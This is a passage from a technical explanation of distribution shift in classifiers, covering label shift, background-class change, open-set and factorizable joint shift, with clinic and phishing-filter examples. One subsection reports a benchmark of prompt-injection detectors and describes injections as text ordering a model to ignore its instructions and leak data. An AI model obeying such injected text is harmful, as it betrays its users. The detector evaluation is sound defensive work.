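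Errors in the diagnosis that a study treats as the truth can produce the same pattern even when the class-conditional distributions match. Suppose a test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the reference diagnosis is right 95% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, with errors independent of the test's. At a prevalence of 5%, half of the people with a positive reference diagnosis are healthy, so the test's measured sensitivity is only 50%. When prevalence rises to 50%, measured sensitivity rises to 86% and measured specificity falls from 90% to 86%. The same thing happens to any classifier evaluated against imperfect labels, so an apparent change in error rates doesn't prove that the class-conditional distributions have changed.

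Even within one disease, the differences between groups can be large enough to affect treatment. *The spectrum effect* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in those with higher pressure. For a patient with a 10% risk before the test, a positive result would raise the risk to 65% in the first group and 30% in the second.

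The medical evidence strengthens Webb and Ting's case because it shows that error rates can vary considerably even in a field where the class usually causes the inputs. But most of it compares different studies, which may recruit different kinds of patients, so it is weaker evidence about a single clinic where a disease becomes more common while the referral rules stay the same. Label shift is more plausible in such a clinic than between a screening programme and a specialist hospital.

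### Checking without target labels

If the classes match, the target marginal must be a mixture of the source's class-conditional distributions:

q(x) = Σ π(y) · p(x|y)

for some set of class proportions π(y). Without target labels, this is the only consequence of label shift that a team can check. Tasche's point that data alone can't distinguish label shift from covariate shift applies when such a mixture fits. If none fits, the data contradict label shift, whereas covariate shift is compatible with any target marginal whose inputs also occur in the source.

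A simple check is to estimate the prevalence in two ways and compare the results. In the bell-curve example, suppose that 20% of target cases are positive, but the positives are milder and follow N(1,1) instead of N(2,1). The share of cases above 1 is then 22.7%, so the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a prevalence estimate of 10.0%. The share above 2 is 5.0%, which gives a prevalence estimate of 5.7%. Under label shift, the two estimates would agree except for sampling error.

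With 10,000 unlabelled cases and known error rates, the standard error of the difference between the estimates is 0.6 points, so a gap of 4.3 points is very unlikely to be chance. With 200 cases the standard error is 4.2 points, and the check would probably miss the problem. Even when the check detects the problem, it shows only that something is wrong, and both estimates are still far below the true 20%.

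Checking for label shift takes more information than estimating the class proportions. If the clinic records only whether patients cough, any share of coughing patients between 10% and 80% fits some prevalence of pneumonia, so only a share outside that range would contradict label shift. The same problem arises with several classes if the team uses only the predicted class. The equations for the class proportions always have a solution when the confusion matrix is invertible, so the only warning sign is a negative proportion. The classifier's scores or the inputs themselves provide a stricter check.

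Lipton and colleagues suggest such a check in an appendix:

1. Estimate the class weights w(y) from the classifier's predictions.
2. Weight each labelled source case by the weight of its class.
3. Use a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, to compare the weighted source with the unlabelled target.
4. See whether the difference is larger than sampling error and errors in the estimated weights would explain.

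If it is, label shift is a poor approximation. Otherwise, some mixture fits the data, but the classes may still not match. The table in the first section gave three explanations for a January in which 24% of patients cough, and all three would pass this check, though only one is label shift.

### Tests that assume label shift

Some tests with similar names check for a different kind of change. Black Box Shift Detection, Lipton and colleagues' test for a change in the distribution of predictions, has the null hypothesis that the class proportions are unchanged. They tried it on handwritten digits, removing some of the fives from the source data to create label shift. When they removed half of the fives, it detected the shift more reliably than a kernel test on the images. It became more sensitive as they trained the classifier longer.

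The test can't confirm label shift, because interpreting its result requires assuming label shift. If a cold spreads among patients without pneumonia, the classifier's outputs change and the test rejects its null hypothesis. A team would be wrong to take this as evidence of more pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues note that the test can sometimes detect other kinds of shift too. Without the label-shift assumption, a rejection shows that the two populations differ but not how. Failing to reject doesn't show that the populations are the same, because two different populations can produce the same distribution of outputs.

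*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) presents a test that uses both labelled and unlabelled data. It works like a series of bets against a null hypothesis, for example that the prevalence is still 50%. In each round, the analyst collects a small batch of labelled cases and some unlabelled ones, fits a model to the labelled cases, predicts the labels of the unlabelled ones, and computes a score that rises with the number of predicted positives. The analyst then repeats the procedure on many datasets drawn from the null distribution. The payoff is the score on the real data divided by the average score over all the datasets, including the real one.

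Under the null hypothesis, the expected payoff is 1, so a bettor can't expect to make money. The team multiplies the payoffs from successive rounds and rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of this ever happening is at most 5%, so the team can check the result after every round and stop whenever it likes. This guarantee doesn't require accurate predictions. In simulations with 15 labelled cases and either 30 or 135 unlabelled ones per round, the method helped detect a rise in prevalence from 50% to 52%, even when the input was only weakly related to the class.

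The method needs new labels in every round and a supply of datasets from the null distribution. If the team has to approximate that distribution, the bound on false alarms rises by the total variation distance between the approximate and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. More importantly, a large payoff shows only that the data don't come from the null distribution. To attribute the difference to a change in class proportions, Tenzer and colleagues assume that the class-conditional distributions are fixed. If they assume instead that the marginal p(x) is fixed, the same statistic tests for concept shift.

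One experiment tested whether private health insurance became more common in California between 2017 and 2019. The distribution of the inputs within each class reportedly stayed the same. Researchers can check this directly because census records include people's insurance status in both years, but a team whose target data have no labels can't do the same.

### What a small labelled sample adds

A team with some labelled target cases can check directly whether the classifier's scores have the same distribution within each class as in the source data, by running an ordinary two-sample test on each class. The team doesn't need to know or estimate the class proportions to do this.

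A check with labels can take far fewer cases than one without. In the bell-curve example with milder positives, labelling 50 randomly chosen target cases would give about 10 positives. Their average would be about 1 instead of 2, with a standard error of 0.32, so the difference is about three standard errors. With 200 unlabelled cases, the two prevalence estimates differed by only about one standard error.

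Labels can also distinguish between explanations that fit the unlabelled data equally well. In the first section's example, the clinic could identify 100 January patients who don't have pneumonia and count how many cough. It should find about 10 if there has been label shift and about 23 under either of the other two explanations. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

Small changes are harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, a team needs about 530 labelled positives, even if it knows the old sensitivity exactly. At a prevalence of 1%, that means labelling about 53,000 randomly chosen cases. A test on 10 positives can therefore miss a substantial change, so a confidence interval for the new sensitivity is more informative than a pass. A team that tests 20 classes whose distributions all match should also expect one false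 alarm at the 5% level.

The team can save work by choosing different numbers of cases from each class, because this doesn't change the distribution of scores within a class. It can't choose cases by their scores without correcting for it. If doctors follow up only the patients whom the classifier flags, every pneumonia patient they find will have a high score, and the classifier will appear to miss no cases. The labels must also be assigned by the same standard in both datasets. If radiologists in the source hospital diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays alone and those in the target hospital also use laboratory tests, the scores within each class could differ even if the patients are alike.

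## What breaks when the background class changes?

Even if pneumonia looks the same and is equally common in two clinics, the other patients can differ considerably, because they include people with colds, asthma, broken ribs or nothing wrong.

### Only the denominator changes

Suppose the positives match in both distribution and prior, so that q(x|1) = p(x|1) and q(1) = p(1), but the negatives don't match. By Bayes' rule, the two posteriors are

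source: p(1|x) = p(1) · p(x|1) / p(x)

target: q(1|x) = p(1) · p(x|1) / q(x)

The numerators are identical, so the posterior changes through the denominator alone:

q(1|x) = p(1|x) · p(x)/q(x)

If an input becomes three times as common while the number of positives with that input stays the same, all the extra cases are negatives, and the chance that a case with that input is positive falls to a third of what it was.

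The lemma about error rates applies to each class separately. The positives still have the same distribution, so the true positive rate stays the same at every cut-off. The false positive rate depends on the negatives, so it can rise or fall by any amount, which changes the precision. AUROC can change too, because it compares positives with negatives.

A team that knows the prevalence hasn't changed can still calculate the new precision without labels, using the prevalence, the true positive rate and the share of cases flagged. But it needs outside evidence about the prevalence, because the usual estimators assume that the negatives, like the positives, have the same distribution in both datasets.

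### Negatives that look like positives

In this example, the source is the bell-curve population with 1% positives, for which the lowest-error cut-off is 3.30. In the target, 1% of cases are still positive and still follow N(2,1). However, 5% of the negatives now follow N(2,1) too, perhaps because a harmless infection raises the level of the same substance in the blood.

| Rule "flag if x is above 3.30" | Source | Target |
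|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.53% |
| AUROC of x | 92.1% | 90.0% |
| Share flagged | 0.14% | 0.62% |
| Precision | 67% | 16% |
| True prevalence | 1% | 1% |
| Prevalence estimated without labels | 1% | 5.95% |

Among 100,000 target cases, the rule flags 97 of the 1,000 positives, as before. It also flags about 525 of the 99,000 negatives, up from 48. AUROC falls by only two points because 95% of the negatives haven't changed, so a team that monitors AUROC could easily overlook the loss of precision.

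The target marginal is

q(x) = 0.01 · N(2,1) + 0.99 · [0.95 · N(0,1) + 0.05 · N(2,1)]

= 0.0595 · N(2,1) + 0.9405 · N(0,1)

The new dataset is still a mixture of the two source classes, so every test for label shift that uses only unlabelled cases will pass, apart from occasional false alarms. Maximum likelihood estimates the prevalence at 5.95%, as does the Rogan-Gladen formula at any cut-off.

Using this estimate to correct the classifier makes it worse. At x = 3.30 the source posterior is 50%. The label-shift correction would raise it to 86%, but the true chance that such a case is positive has fallen to 14.5%.

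Raising the cut-off doesn't help either. At every value of x there are 4.95 lookalikes for each positive, so precision can't exceed 1/5.95, or 16.8%. To do better, the clinic would need another measurement that distinguishes lookalikes from positives. It could discover the problem by following up 50 flagged patients, since about 8 would have the disease instead of the expected 33.

### Phishing filters

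A phishing filter looks for emails that try to steal passwords or money, and its background class is legitimate mail. Privacy rules often prevent organisations from collecting their own labelled legitimate mail, so they set the filter's cut-off on public collections. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested how well such cut-offs transfer. They trained three kinds of classifier on older phishing emails and legitimate mail from 2002, and set each cut-off to flag 1% of the legitimate mail in a validation set. They applied the classifiers to DataPhish 2025, a collection of human-written emails and rewrites by language models.

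The classifiers flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of the legitimate mail in DataPhish, compared with 0.9% to 1.2% of the held-out legitimate mail from the original collections. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would have about 2,000 false alarms instead of about 100. With the cut-off set above the score of every legitimate email in the validation set, the best of the three classifiers still flagged 8.9% of the legitimate mail in DataPhish.

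Both classes came from a new collection in this test, so it doesn't isolate a change in the background class. But the false positive rate depends only on legitimate mail, so only the change in legitimate mail can have raised it.

Hakim and colleagues attribute the failure to the cut-offs, because the classifiers still ranked the new mail well, with AUROCs of 0.977 to 0.989. That is mostly right, but the classifiers also lost some detection at strict cut-offs, which is hard to see in AUROC. With cut-offs set from the DataPhish labels to flag exactly 1% of legitimate mail, they would have found 66% to 74% of the phishing. The same methods trained and calibrated on DataPhish found 86% to 94% at about the same false positive rate.

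A second experiment matched the positives more closely. The phishing emails came from one collection throughout, and only the legitimate mail changed between calibration and use. The table gives the share of legitimate mail that the better trained classifier flagged, with the cut-off set for 1%:

| Legitimate mail used for calibration | Legitimate mail in use | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
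| Broad traffic from 2008 | Academic mailing list | 0.3% |
| Broad traffic from 2008 | Mail from 2002 | 0.1% |
| Academic mailing list | Broad traffic from 2008 | 58.4% |
| Academic mailing list | Mail from 2002 | 55.5% |
| Mail from 2002 | Broad traffic from 2008 | 11.1% |
| Mail from 2002 | Academic mailing list | 7.6% |

The effect depends heavily on the direction of the change. A classifier calibrated on a single academic list flagged most ordinary mail, while one calibrated on broad traffic stayed within its false-positive limit on the academic list. A varied sample of negatives is therefore safer for calibration than a narrow one, though it can't cover kinds of mail that don't exist yet.

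When the researchers changed only the phishing, from human-written attacks in training to attacks written by language models in testing, no method's false positive rate exceeded 1.2%. False positives depend only on the legitimate mail, which came from the same distribution, so the rate could change only through sampling error. More informatively, the three trained classifiers detected these attacks about as often as human-written ones.

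Hakim and colleagues propose a detector, CyberCane, that scores an email by its similarity to known phishing and a few fixed rules. Legitimate mail affects only the cut-off, not the score. In the main test, CyberCane flagged 5.4% of legitimate mail and found 86.4% of the phishing. The design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the false positive rate still depends on how much the new legitimate mail resembles phishing. With the cut-off set on the academic list, CyberCane flagged 26.9% of the legitimate mail in DataPhish. When the legitimate mail hadn't changed, its detection rate was four to six percentage points lower than that of the trained classifiers.

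The researchers also tried to reset the cut-offs without labels. They fitted two normal distributions to the scores of the unlabelled new mail, treated the lower one as legitimate, and put the cut-off at its 99th percentile. On DataPhish, this reduced the best trained classifier's false positive rate to 0.8–8.3%, depending on the original calibration mail. On the older collections, the rate was 0.2–3.4%. The method assumes that legitimate and phishing emails form separate groups of scores. In the bell-curve example with lookalikes, it would put the cut-off at 2.33 and flag 2.8% of the negatives instead of 1%, because the lookalikes' scores fall in the upper group.

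### Prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model ignore its instructions, for instance by ordering it to reveal confidential data. Some developers put a classifier in front of the model to block such text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested several of these classifiers on 250 benign texts and 250 attacks from each of four specialised fields.

A logistic regression based on word frequencies flagged 5.1% of ordinary benign prompts as attacks. It flagged none of the medical text, 0.4% of the computer code and 1.2% of the financial text, but 25.2% of the legal text, which came from the European Court of Human Rights. It still detected 96.8% of the attacks phrased in legal language. If 1% of inputs were attacks, precision on legal text would be 3.7%, compared with 16% if the false positive rate were the same as on ordinary prompts.

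Both classes changed here too, because the researchers generated new attacks in each field's vocabulary. One detector, a small neural network called DistilBERT, detected only 43.5% of the attacks in the computer-code test, although its false positive rate was just 2.9%. For this detector, the attacks evidently no longer matched those in its training data.

Shire and Kim trained DistilBERT five times, changing only the random seed. Its F-measure on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points across these runs. On legal text, its false positive rate averaged 25.4% with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. Classifiers that score almost the same on the source data can therefore have very different false positive rates on an unfamiliar background, so a team can't infer one model's rate from another's.

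A larger network, DeBERTa, flagged 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts but 31.4% of 872 benign prompts on subjects such as security and system instructions. The researchers chose these 872 prompts to be difficult, so 31.4% is not an estimate of the error rate in normal use. However, the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If such prompts made up 5% of benign traffic and the rest were ordinary, DeBERTa would flag 2.8% of it, and if they made up 20%, it would flag 7.3%.

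Many of these prompts behave like the lookalikes in the bell-curve example. No cut-off brought the false positive rate on this set down to 10% while keeping the F-measure on ordinary data at 0.95 or above. DeBERTa's lowest false positive rate under that F-measure condition averaged 22.6%. Adding specially written security-related prompts to the training data as negatives almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written the same way, but many remained on prompts from public collections.

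### Learning from positives and unlabelled cases

A team that distrusts its old negatives can discard them. It then has labelled positives from the source and an unlabelled sample from the target, in which

q(x) = π · p(x|1) + (1 − π) · q(x|0)

Positive-unlabelled learning means building a classifier from confirmed positives and unlabelled cases. Both the prevalence π and the distribution of the negatives are unknown. Ecologists, for example, may have confirmed sightings of a species and a larger sample of sites where nobody knows whether the species is present.

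*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) treats this as a special case of open-set label shift, in which the known classes keep their class-conditional distributions, their priors may change, and one new class may appear in the target. The problem reduces to ordinary label shift if no new class appears, and to positive-unlabelled learning if there is only one known class. The clinic could treat pneumonia as the known class and all other target patients as the new one.

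If the team can find the target priors, it can recover the new class's distribution by subtracting the known classes' contributions from the target marginal and dividing the remainder by the new class's prior. Bayes' rule then gives the posteriors.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, show that the priors can't be determined without further assumptions. Given any solution, we can relabel half of every known class as members of the new class. This halves the known priors and changes the new class's distribution, but the target marginal stays the same. Any other fraction works too, so infinitely many solutions fit.

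In the bell-curve example with lookalikes, a prevalence of 1% fits if 5% of the negatives look like positives. A prevalence of 3% fits if about 3% of them do, and 5.95% fits if none do. No higher prevalence fits, because the positives can't account for more cases at x than there are. This requires π · p(x|1) ≤ q(x) at every x, so

π ≤ q(x)/p(x|1) for every x

In the example, the ratio on the right approaches 5.95% as x increases.

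One way to choose among these solutions is to take the highest prevalence that fits. This is correct if the negatives are "irreducible", meaning that their distribution isn't a mixture that includes the positives' distribution. The lookalikes violate this assumption, so the estimate is again 5.95%, even though the team has discarded its old negatives. If the team knows from elsewhere that the prevalence is 1%, it can subtract the positives and recover the distribution of the negatives.

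The unlabelled sample can also become outdated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Augmented Classes*, give the example of a classifier trained on labelled pictures of cats and unlabelled pictures of cats and other things, and later applied to pictures that include tigers. They use the class proportions and a newer unlabelled sample containing some tigers to estimate the error on all three classes without bias.

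### When a new class can be separated out

Garg and colleagues prove that the target priors can be recovered under either of two conditions.

Strong positivity requires each known class to produce some inputs that no other class, including the new one, produces. Suppose 30% of pneumonia patients have a marker in their blood that nobody else has, and 20% of bronchitis patients have a different marker exclusive to them. If 6% of the target patients have the first marker, then 6/30, or 20%, have pneumonia. If 5% have the second, then 5/20, or 25%, have bronchitis. The remaining 55% belong to the new class. The method doesn't require knowing the markers in advance, because for each known class, the ratio q(x)/p(x|y) is lowest where only that class occurs, and its value there is the class's prior.

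Separability allows the known classes to overlap with each other, as long as their distributions are linearly independent, but the new class must never produce an input that a known class can produce. Any target input that a known class could produce then belongs to a known class, so ordinary label-shift methods can estimate the proportions of the known classes among those inputs.

A weaker condition is necessary but not sufficient. There must be a region of inputs where the new class never occurs and where the known classes have linearly independent distributions. The location of this region is unknown, and in some cases two different regions could each satisfy the condition but lead to different priors.

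Under strong positivity, a team could in principle solve a separate positive-unlabelled problem for each known class and assign whatever is left to the new class. Garg and colleagues found that this works badly with many classes, because the errors add up and the new class's share comes out much too low. Their method, PULSE, instead has two stages:

1. Estimate how the proportions of the known classes have changed relative to each other, and resample the source data to match.
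2. Treat the resampled source as a single "positive" class and the target as the unlabelled sample, then estimate the new class's share and train a classifier to separate it from the rest.

For each known class, the final classifier multiplies the probability that a case belongs to any known class by the corrected probability of that class. On shifts constructed from seven datasets of images, text, cells and medical scans, PULSE improved accuracy on the target by 10% to 25% over more general methods for handling new classes.

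### Assuming a model for the new class

Normal distributions overlap everywhere, so they satisfy neither condition. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the density of every class, including the new one, is related to that of a baseline class by

density of class k = (density of the baseline class) · exp(α + β · φ(x))

φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance, and α and β are unknown numbers that differ between classes. The model is semiparametric because the baseline density can have any shape, but the likelihood ratios must have this form. Logistic regression makes the same assumption about likelihood ratios.

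This rules out the relabelling argument. Moving half of a known class into the new class makes the new class a mixture, and a mixture of two such densities generally doesn't have the required form. Liu and colleagues prove that the priors can then be recovered if the classes are distinct and the new class does occur. They estimate the priors by maximum likelihood with an EM algorithm and provide confidence intervals.

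They compared their method with PULSE on simulated data with four normally distributed classes, one of them new. Their estimates of the class proportions had a relative bias of at most 1%, while PULSE's were up to 12.5% off. This comparison favoured their method, since the data satisfied its assumptions and violated PULSE's.

They also used a dataset of mobile phones in four price ranges and left the most expensive range out of the training data. That range made up 40% of the target, and they estimated its share at 41.4% (95% confidence interval 38.7% to 44.2%). PULSE's estimate of 38.8% was about as good, but PULSE also estimated the share of one known class at 36.8% when it was actually 20%. The new method classified 94.5% of phones correctly, against 78.9% for PULSE. The researchers split each known price range at random, which guaranteed that these classes matched, so the test is weak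 evidence of how the method would perform if they didn't.

The method can also give a precise but wrong estimate if the model doesn't describe the new class. In the bell-curve example with lookalikes, the negatives are a mixture, so they don't have the form the model requires. But the model can still fit the target marginal perfectly with 5.95% positives and N(0,1) negatives. With enough data, the confidence interval would narrow around 5.95% and exclude the true prevalence of 1%.

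### When the known classes shift too

All of these methods assume that the known classes match. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) drops this assumption. In that paper, "background shift" means any change in the distribution of the known classes, so "background" refers to those classes, not the catch-all class. For example, a hospital's known types of tumour might look different in patients from another region, while a new type also appears.

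Strong positivity is provably no longer enough when the background class changes. For any algorithm, there are cases where strong positivity holds and a perfect classifier exists, but the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%.

Suppose half of a known class's source cases are type A and half are type B, the target contains 20% type A and 80% type B, and the new class never produces type A. If the known class keeps its even mix in the target, it makes up 40% of target cases and the new class makes up the rest. If its mix can change, all the target cases might belong to the known class, or only the type A cases might, with every type B case new. In both of these scenarios, a perfect classifier exists, and strong positivity holds because the new class never produces type A. But the correct labels for type B are opposite in the two scenarios, and unlabelled data can't show which are right.

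Chaudhari and colleagues therefore require that some classifier can separate the new class from the known ones without error, and that the known classes produce no inputs in the target that they couldn't produce in the source. In the example, type B occurs in the source, so its target cases must belong to the known class. The proportions and the distributions within the known classes may otherwise change in any way.

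Under these assumptions, cases are new if they fall outside the range of the source data. With a finite sample, it is hard to distinguish inputs that never occur in the source from those that are rare. A common approach is to train a domain discriminator to tell target cases from source cases, and to treat the cases it most confidently assigns to the target as new. This works with unlimited data, but with limited data the discriminator may learn the shift in the known classes instead, especially if the new class is small.

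Their method, CoLOR, learns a rule that flags a given share of target cases as new while flagging as few source cases as possible. The share of new cases is unknown, so the researchers train a neural network with a separate output for each of several possible shares. They then choose the output that flags the most target cases while flagging less than 1% of held-out source cases. The same network also learns to tell the known classes apart.

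Suppose a known type of case rises from 10% of the source to 40% of the target. A discriminator might flag these cases because they are four times as common in the target. CoLOR's limit prevents this, since flagging them all would flag 10% of the source. But the limit doesn't prevent the same error for types that make up less than 1% of the source. If one of these grew to 10% of the target, CoLOR could mistake it for a new class.

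The researchers tested CoLOR on SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs. The known classes were kinds of indoor scene, and the new class was a kind of outdoor scene that made up about 7% of the target. They created background shift by changing the mix of subtypes within the known classes. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting the new class. ANNA is a method designed for images.

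| Method | Without background shift | With background shift |
|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| ANNA | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| PULSE | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The domain discriminator was perfect until the known classes shifted, which supports the explanation that it fails to distinguish the two kinds of change. PULSE already scored poorly without a shift in the known classes, so background shift can't be the main reason for its low score here.

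CoLOR's advantage was smaller on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.33, against 0.24 for the next best method. On Amazon product reviews, where the researchers changed the balance of positive and negative reviews, the area was 0.54 against 0.51. CoLOR scored 0.59 on CIFAR-100, slightly below PULSE's 0.62, on a measure that combines detecting the new class with classifying the known ones.

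Better features can also reduce the effect of background shift. On SUN397, a standard image network trained only on source data classified 72% of the known target cases correctly, and CoLOR raised this to 83%. With a much larger pretrained network, source-only training reached 97% and CoLOR reached 98%.

These results depend on the new class being separable. Outdoor scenes look different from indoor ones, but a new disease might produce the same X-rays as pneumonia. Its cases would fall within the range of the source data, so CoLOR could not identify them as new.

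## Do weaker conditions than matching classes still allow transfer?

A classifier's probabilities can stay correct, or at least correctable, even when neither class's distribution matches. When the clinic in an earlier example turned away half of the patients who didn't cough, the share who coughed rose in both classes, but a coughing patient still had a 7.5% chance of pneumonia. The correction from the section on known class proportions works as long as all the classes change in the same way.

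### When reweighting still works

Suppose the target distribution is the source distribution multiplied by one function of the input and another of the class:

q(x,y) = g(x) · b(y) · p(x,y)

To get the target posterior, divide by the sum over all classes. The factor g(x) is in every term, so it cancels:

q(y|x) = b(y) · p(y|x) / Σ b(k) · p(k|x)

This is the label-shift correction with b(y) in place of the class weight. Conversely, if the target posterior has this form for some b, then setting g(x) to [q(x)/p(x)] / Σ b(k) · p(k|x) gives the factorisation above. Reweighting the source posterior by class therefore gives the target posterior if and only if the factorisation holds.

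He, Yang and Wang proposed it in 2021 under the name "factorizable joint shift". Label shift is the special case in which g is constant, and covariate shift is the one in which b is constant. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, restates the condition in terms of likelihood ratios. For any two classes i and j,

q(x|i)/q(x|j) = c · p(x|i)/p(x|j)

where c may depend on the two classes but not on x. Under label shift, c is 1.

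With two classes, the target posterior rises whenever the source posterior does, so the source posterior still gives the best possible ranking of target cases, but the AUROC and error rates can change. Suppose a screening programme for the balanced bell-curve population refers only patients with x between 0 and 2, because the others have clear results. The posterior at each x stays the same, but the AUROC falls from 92.1% to 77.9% because the remaining patients are harder to tell apart. No other ranking by x would do better. The rule "flag if x is above 1" now wrongly flags 28.5% of negatives instead of 15.9%.

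### An outbreak followed by a change in referrals

Every factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Dong, Jiang and Yang observed this for class labels, and *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) proves it for labels of any kind, including numerical ones.

For example, suppose an outbreak raises the prevalence of pneumonia among people seeking care from 1% to 20%, and the clinic then turns away half of those without a cough. Of the people seeking care, 16% have pneumonia and a cough, 4% have pneumonia without a cough, 8% have only a cough and 72% have neither. The clinic sees everyone with a cough and half of each group without one, so 38.7% of its patients cough and 29% have pneumonia. A coughing patient has a 16/24, or 67%, chance of pneumonia, the same as if the clinic had turned no one away.

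The correct factor for the posterior odds is b(1)/b(0) = (20/80)/(1/99) = 24.75, which accounts for the outbreak alone. The ordinary correction would instead use the prevalence among the clinic's patients, whose prior odds are 40.5 times the source prior odds. That would give a coughing patient a 77% chance of pneumonia, which is too high because it counts the cough twice. The referral rule has already raised the share of pneumonia patients by selecting on the cough.

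### What unlabelled target data can identify

Unlabelled target data are usually enough to determine the new posteriors under label shift or covariate shift, but not under factorizable joint shift. In that setting, the ratio of the target joint density to the source joint density is g(x)b(y), where x is the features and y is the label. The data can't determine the posteriors because for any choice of b there is a g that reproduces the target feature marginal exactly.

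Tasche proves a strong version of this for two classes. If every input can come from either class, then any prevalence strictly between 0% and 100% is compatible with any target marginal that the source inputs can cover. The clinic's unlabelled data therefore support very different conclusions:

| Assumption | Prevalence among patients seen | Coughing patients with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 3% | 7.5% |
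| Label shift | 41% | 85% |
| Factorizable joint shift, prevalence unknown | anything between 0% and 100% | anything between 0% and 100% |
| Factorizable joint shift, prevalence known to be 29% | 29% | 67% |

In the last row, one outside figure can resolve the ambiguity. The clinic multiplies the odds by different factors until its corrected posteriors average 29% over the patients it sees. A factor of 24.75 achieves this, giving the 38.7% who cough a 66.7% chance of pneumonia and the others a 5.3% chance. Tasche proves that with two classes there is only one such factor, unless the inputs carry no information about the class. With more classes, there is one unknown factor for each class but the last, and Tasche doesn't prove that a solution always exists or is unique.

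He et al. proposed "joint importance aligning", a method that seemed to spare users from having to assume either label shift or covariate shift. Tasche points out that the version for unlabelled targets tends to return covariate shift, because one of its formulas implicitly assumes that the posteriors are unchanged. Users of that version may therefore be assuming covariate shift without knowing it.

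### General conditional shift

Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, add a restriction that makes the target distribution identifiable. They assume that a single function g describes the change within every class:

q(x|y) = g(x) · p(x|y)

They were motivated by COVID-19, which changed the symptoms seen among patients with the same disease. Under this assumption, b(y) equals the ordinary class weight q(y)/p(y), so the label-shift correction applies unchanged. They prove that unlabelled target data determine both the class proportions and g if every class occurs in the target and the source's class-conditional distributions are linearly independent.

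A test with three possible readings illustrates the assumption (the numbers are invented). Medium readings become twice as common in both classes, and the other readings become less common by the same factor:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives in the source | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Negatives in the source | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Positives in the target | 5.7% | 60% | 34.3% |
| Negatives in the target | 34.3% | 60% | 5.7% |
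| All target cases, if 20% are positive | 28.6% | 60% | 11.4% |

The Rogan-Gladen formula now fails because the error rates have changed. Flagging only high readings gives a prevalence estimate of 2.9%, and flagging medium and high readings gives 62.9%. Maximum likelihood gives exactly 20%. Medium readings are equally common in both classes, so their number doesn't affect the maximum-likelihood estimate, which depends only on the ratio of high to low readings. A team that compared the two Rogan-Gladen estimates would correctly reject the label-shift assumption, but would be wrong to reject the maximum-likelihood estimate too.

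Tasche reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. The EM algorithm searches for the label shift that best reproduces the target marginal. If the best fit is imperfect, a function g can often account for the discrepancy without changing the corrected posteriors. An imperfect fit therefore needn't matter to a user who wants only posteriors, but it does matter to one who wants the distribution of inputs within each class.

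The assumption requires g to average exactly 1 over the source cases of every class, because the probabilities within each class must sum to one. If g describes which patients a clinic accepts, the clinic must accept the same share of every class. The referral rule in the earlier example violates the assumption because it accepts 90% of pneumonia patients and 55% of the others. As a result, maximum likelihood gives the 41% in the table instead of 29%. Selecting patients by a symptom that helps to predict the disease will usually violate the assumption.

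Lang and Liu estimate the source posteriors with a deep network, then estimate the class proportions by maximum likelihood. They do not need to estimate g. When the posteriors depend on the inputs through functions of only a few variables each, the classifier's excess error shrinks at a rate set by that smaller number. Their method therefore avoids a problem that Maity and colleagues found, which is that methods learn very slowly when they must allow for any smooth function of many inputs.

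### When g moves cases to where the model is inaccurate

The factor g(x) cancels for true posteriors, but a trained model only approximates them, most accurately where the source had many cases. Tasche's *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* repeats Storkey's warning that estimates made on the source can be badly biased in the regions where most target cases lie.

Suppose a classifier's probabilities are off by one percentage point for adults, who make up 99% of the source, and by 30 points for children, who make up the rest. Its average error on the source is 1.3 points. In a family clinic where half of the patients are children, the average error is 15.5 points, even if every patient's true posterior is unchanged. A calibration check on the source as a whole could easily miss the large error for children.

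Importance weighting with q(x)/p(x) can reduce this error, but it usually increases variance. Weighting cannot help if the source contains no children.

Leaving out useful inputs creates a second difficulty. If the class-conditional distributions match, any summary of the inputs, such as a classifier's score, also matches within each class. Tasche shows that covariate shift, by contrast, can be lost when the inputs are summarized. In his example, 30% of source cases are positive, and readings follow N(0,1) for negatives and N(1.5,1) for positives. The target readings have a mean of 2.5, and the posterior at each reading stays the same. Averaging this posterior over the target gives a prevalence of about 76%.

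Now suppose a team records only whether the reading is above 0.75. On the source, 59% of cases above that value and 11% of those below it are positive. About 92% of target cases are above it, so the team would estimate a prevalence of 56%. This is too low because, among cases above 0.75, those in the target tend to have higher readings than those in the source and are therefore more often positive. Tasche proves that a summary of the inputs is guaranteed to preserve covariate shift only if it keeps everything in them that helps predict the class. A team that relies on a fixed posterior should therefore keep all the useful inputs, whereas under label shift it can discard some.

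### Classes that match within groups

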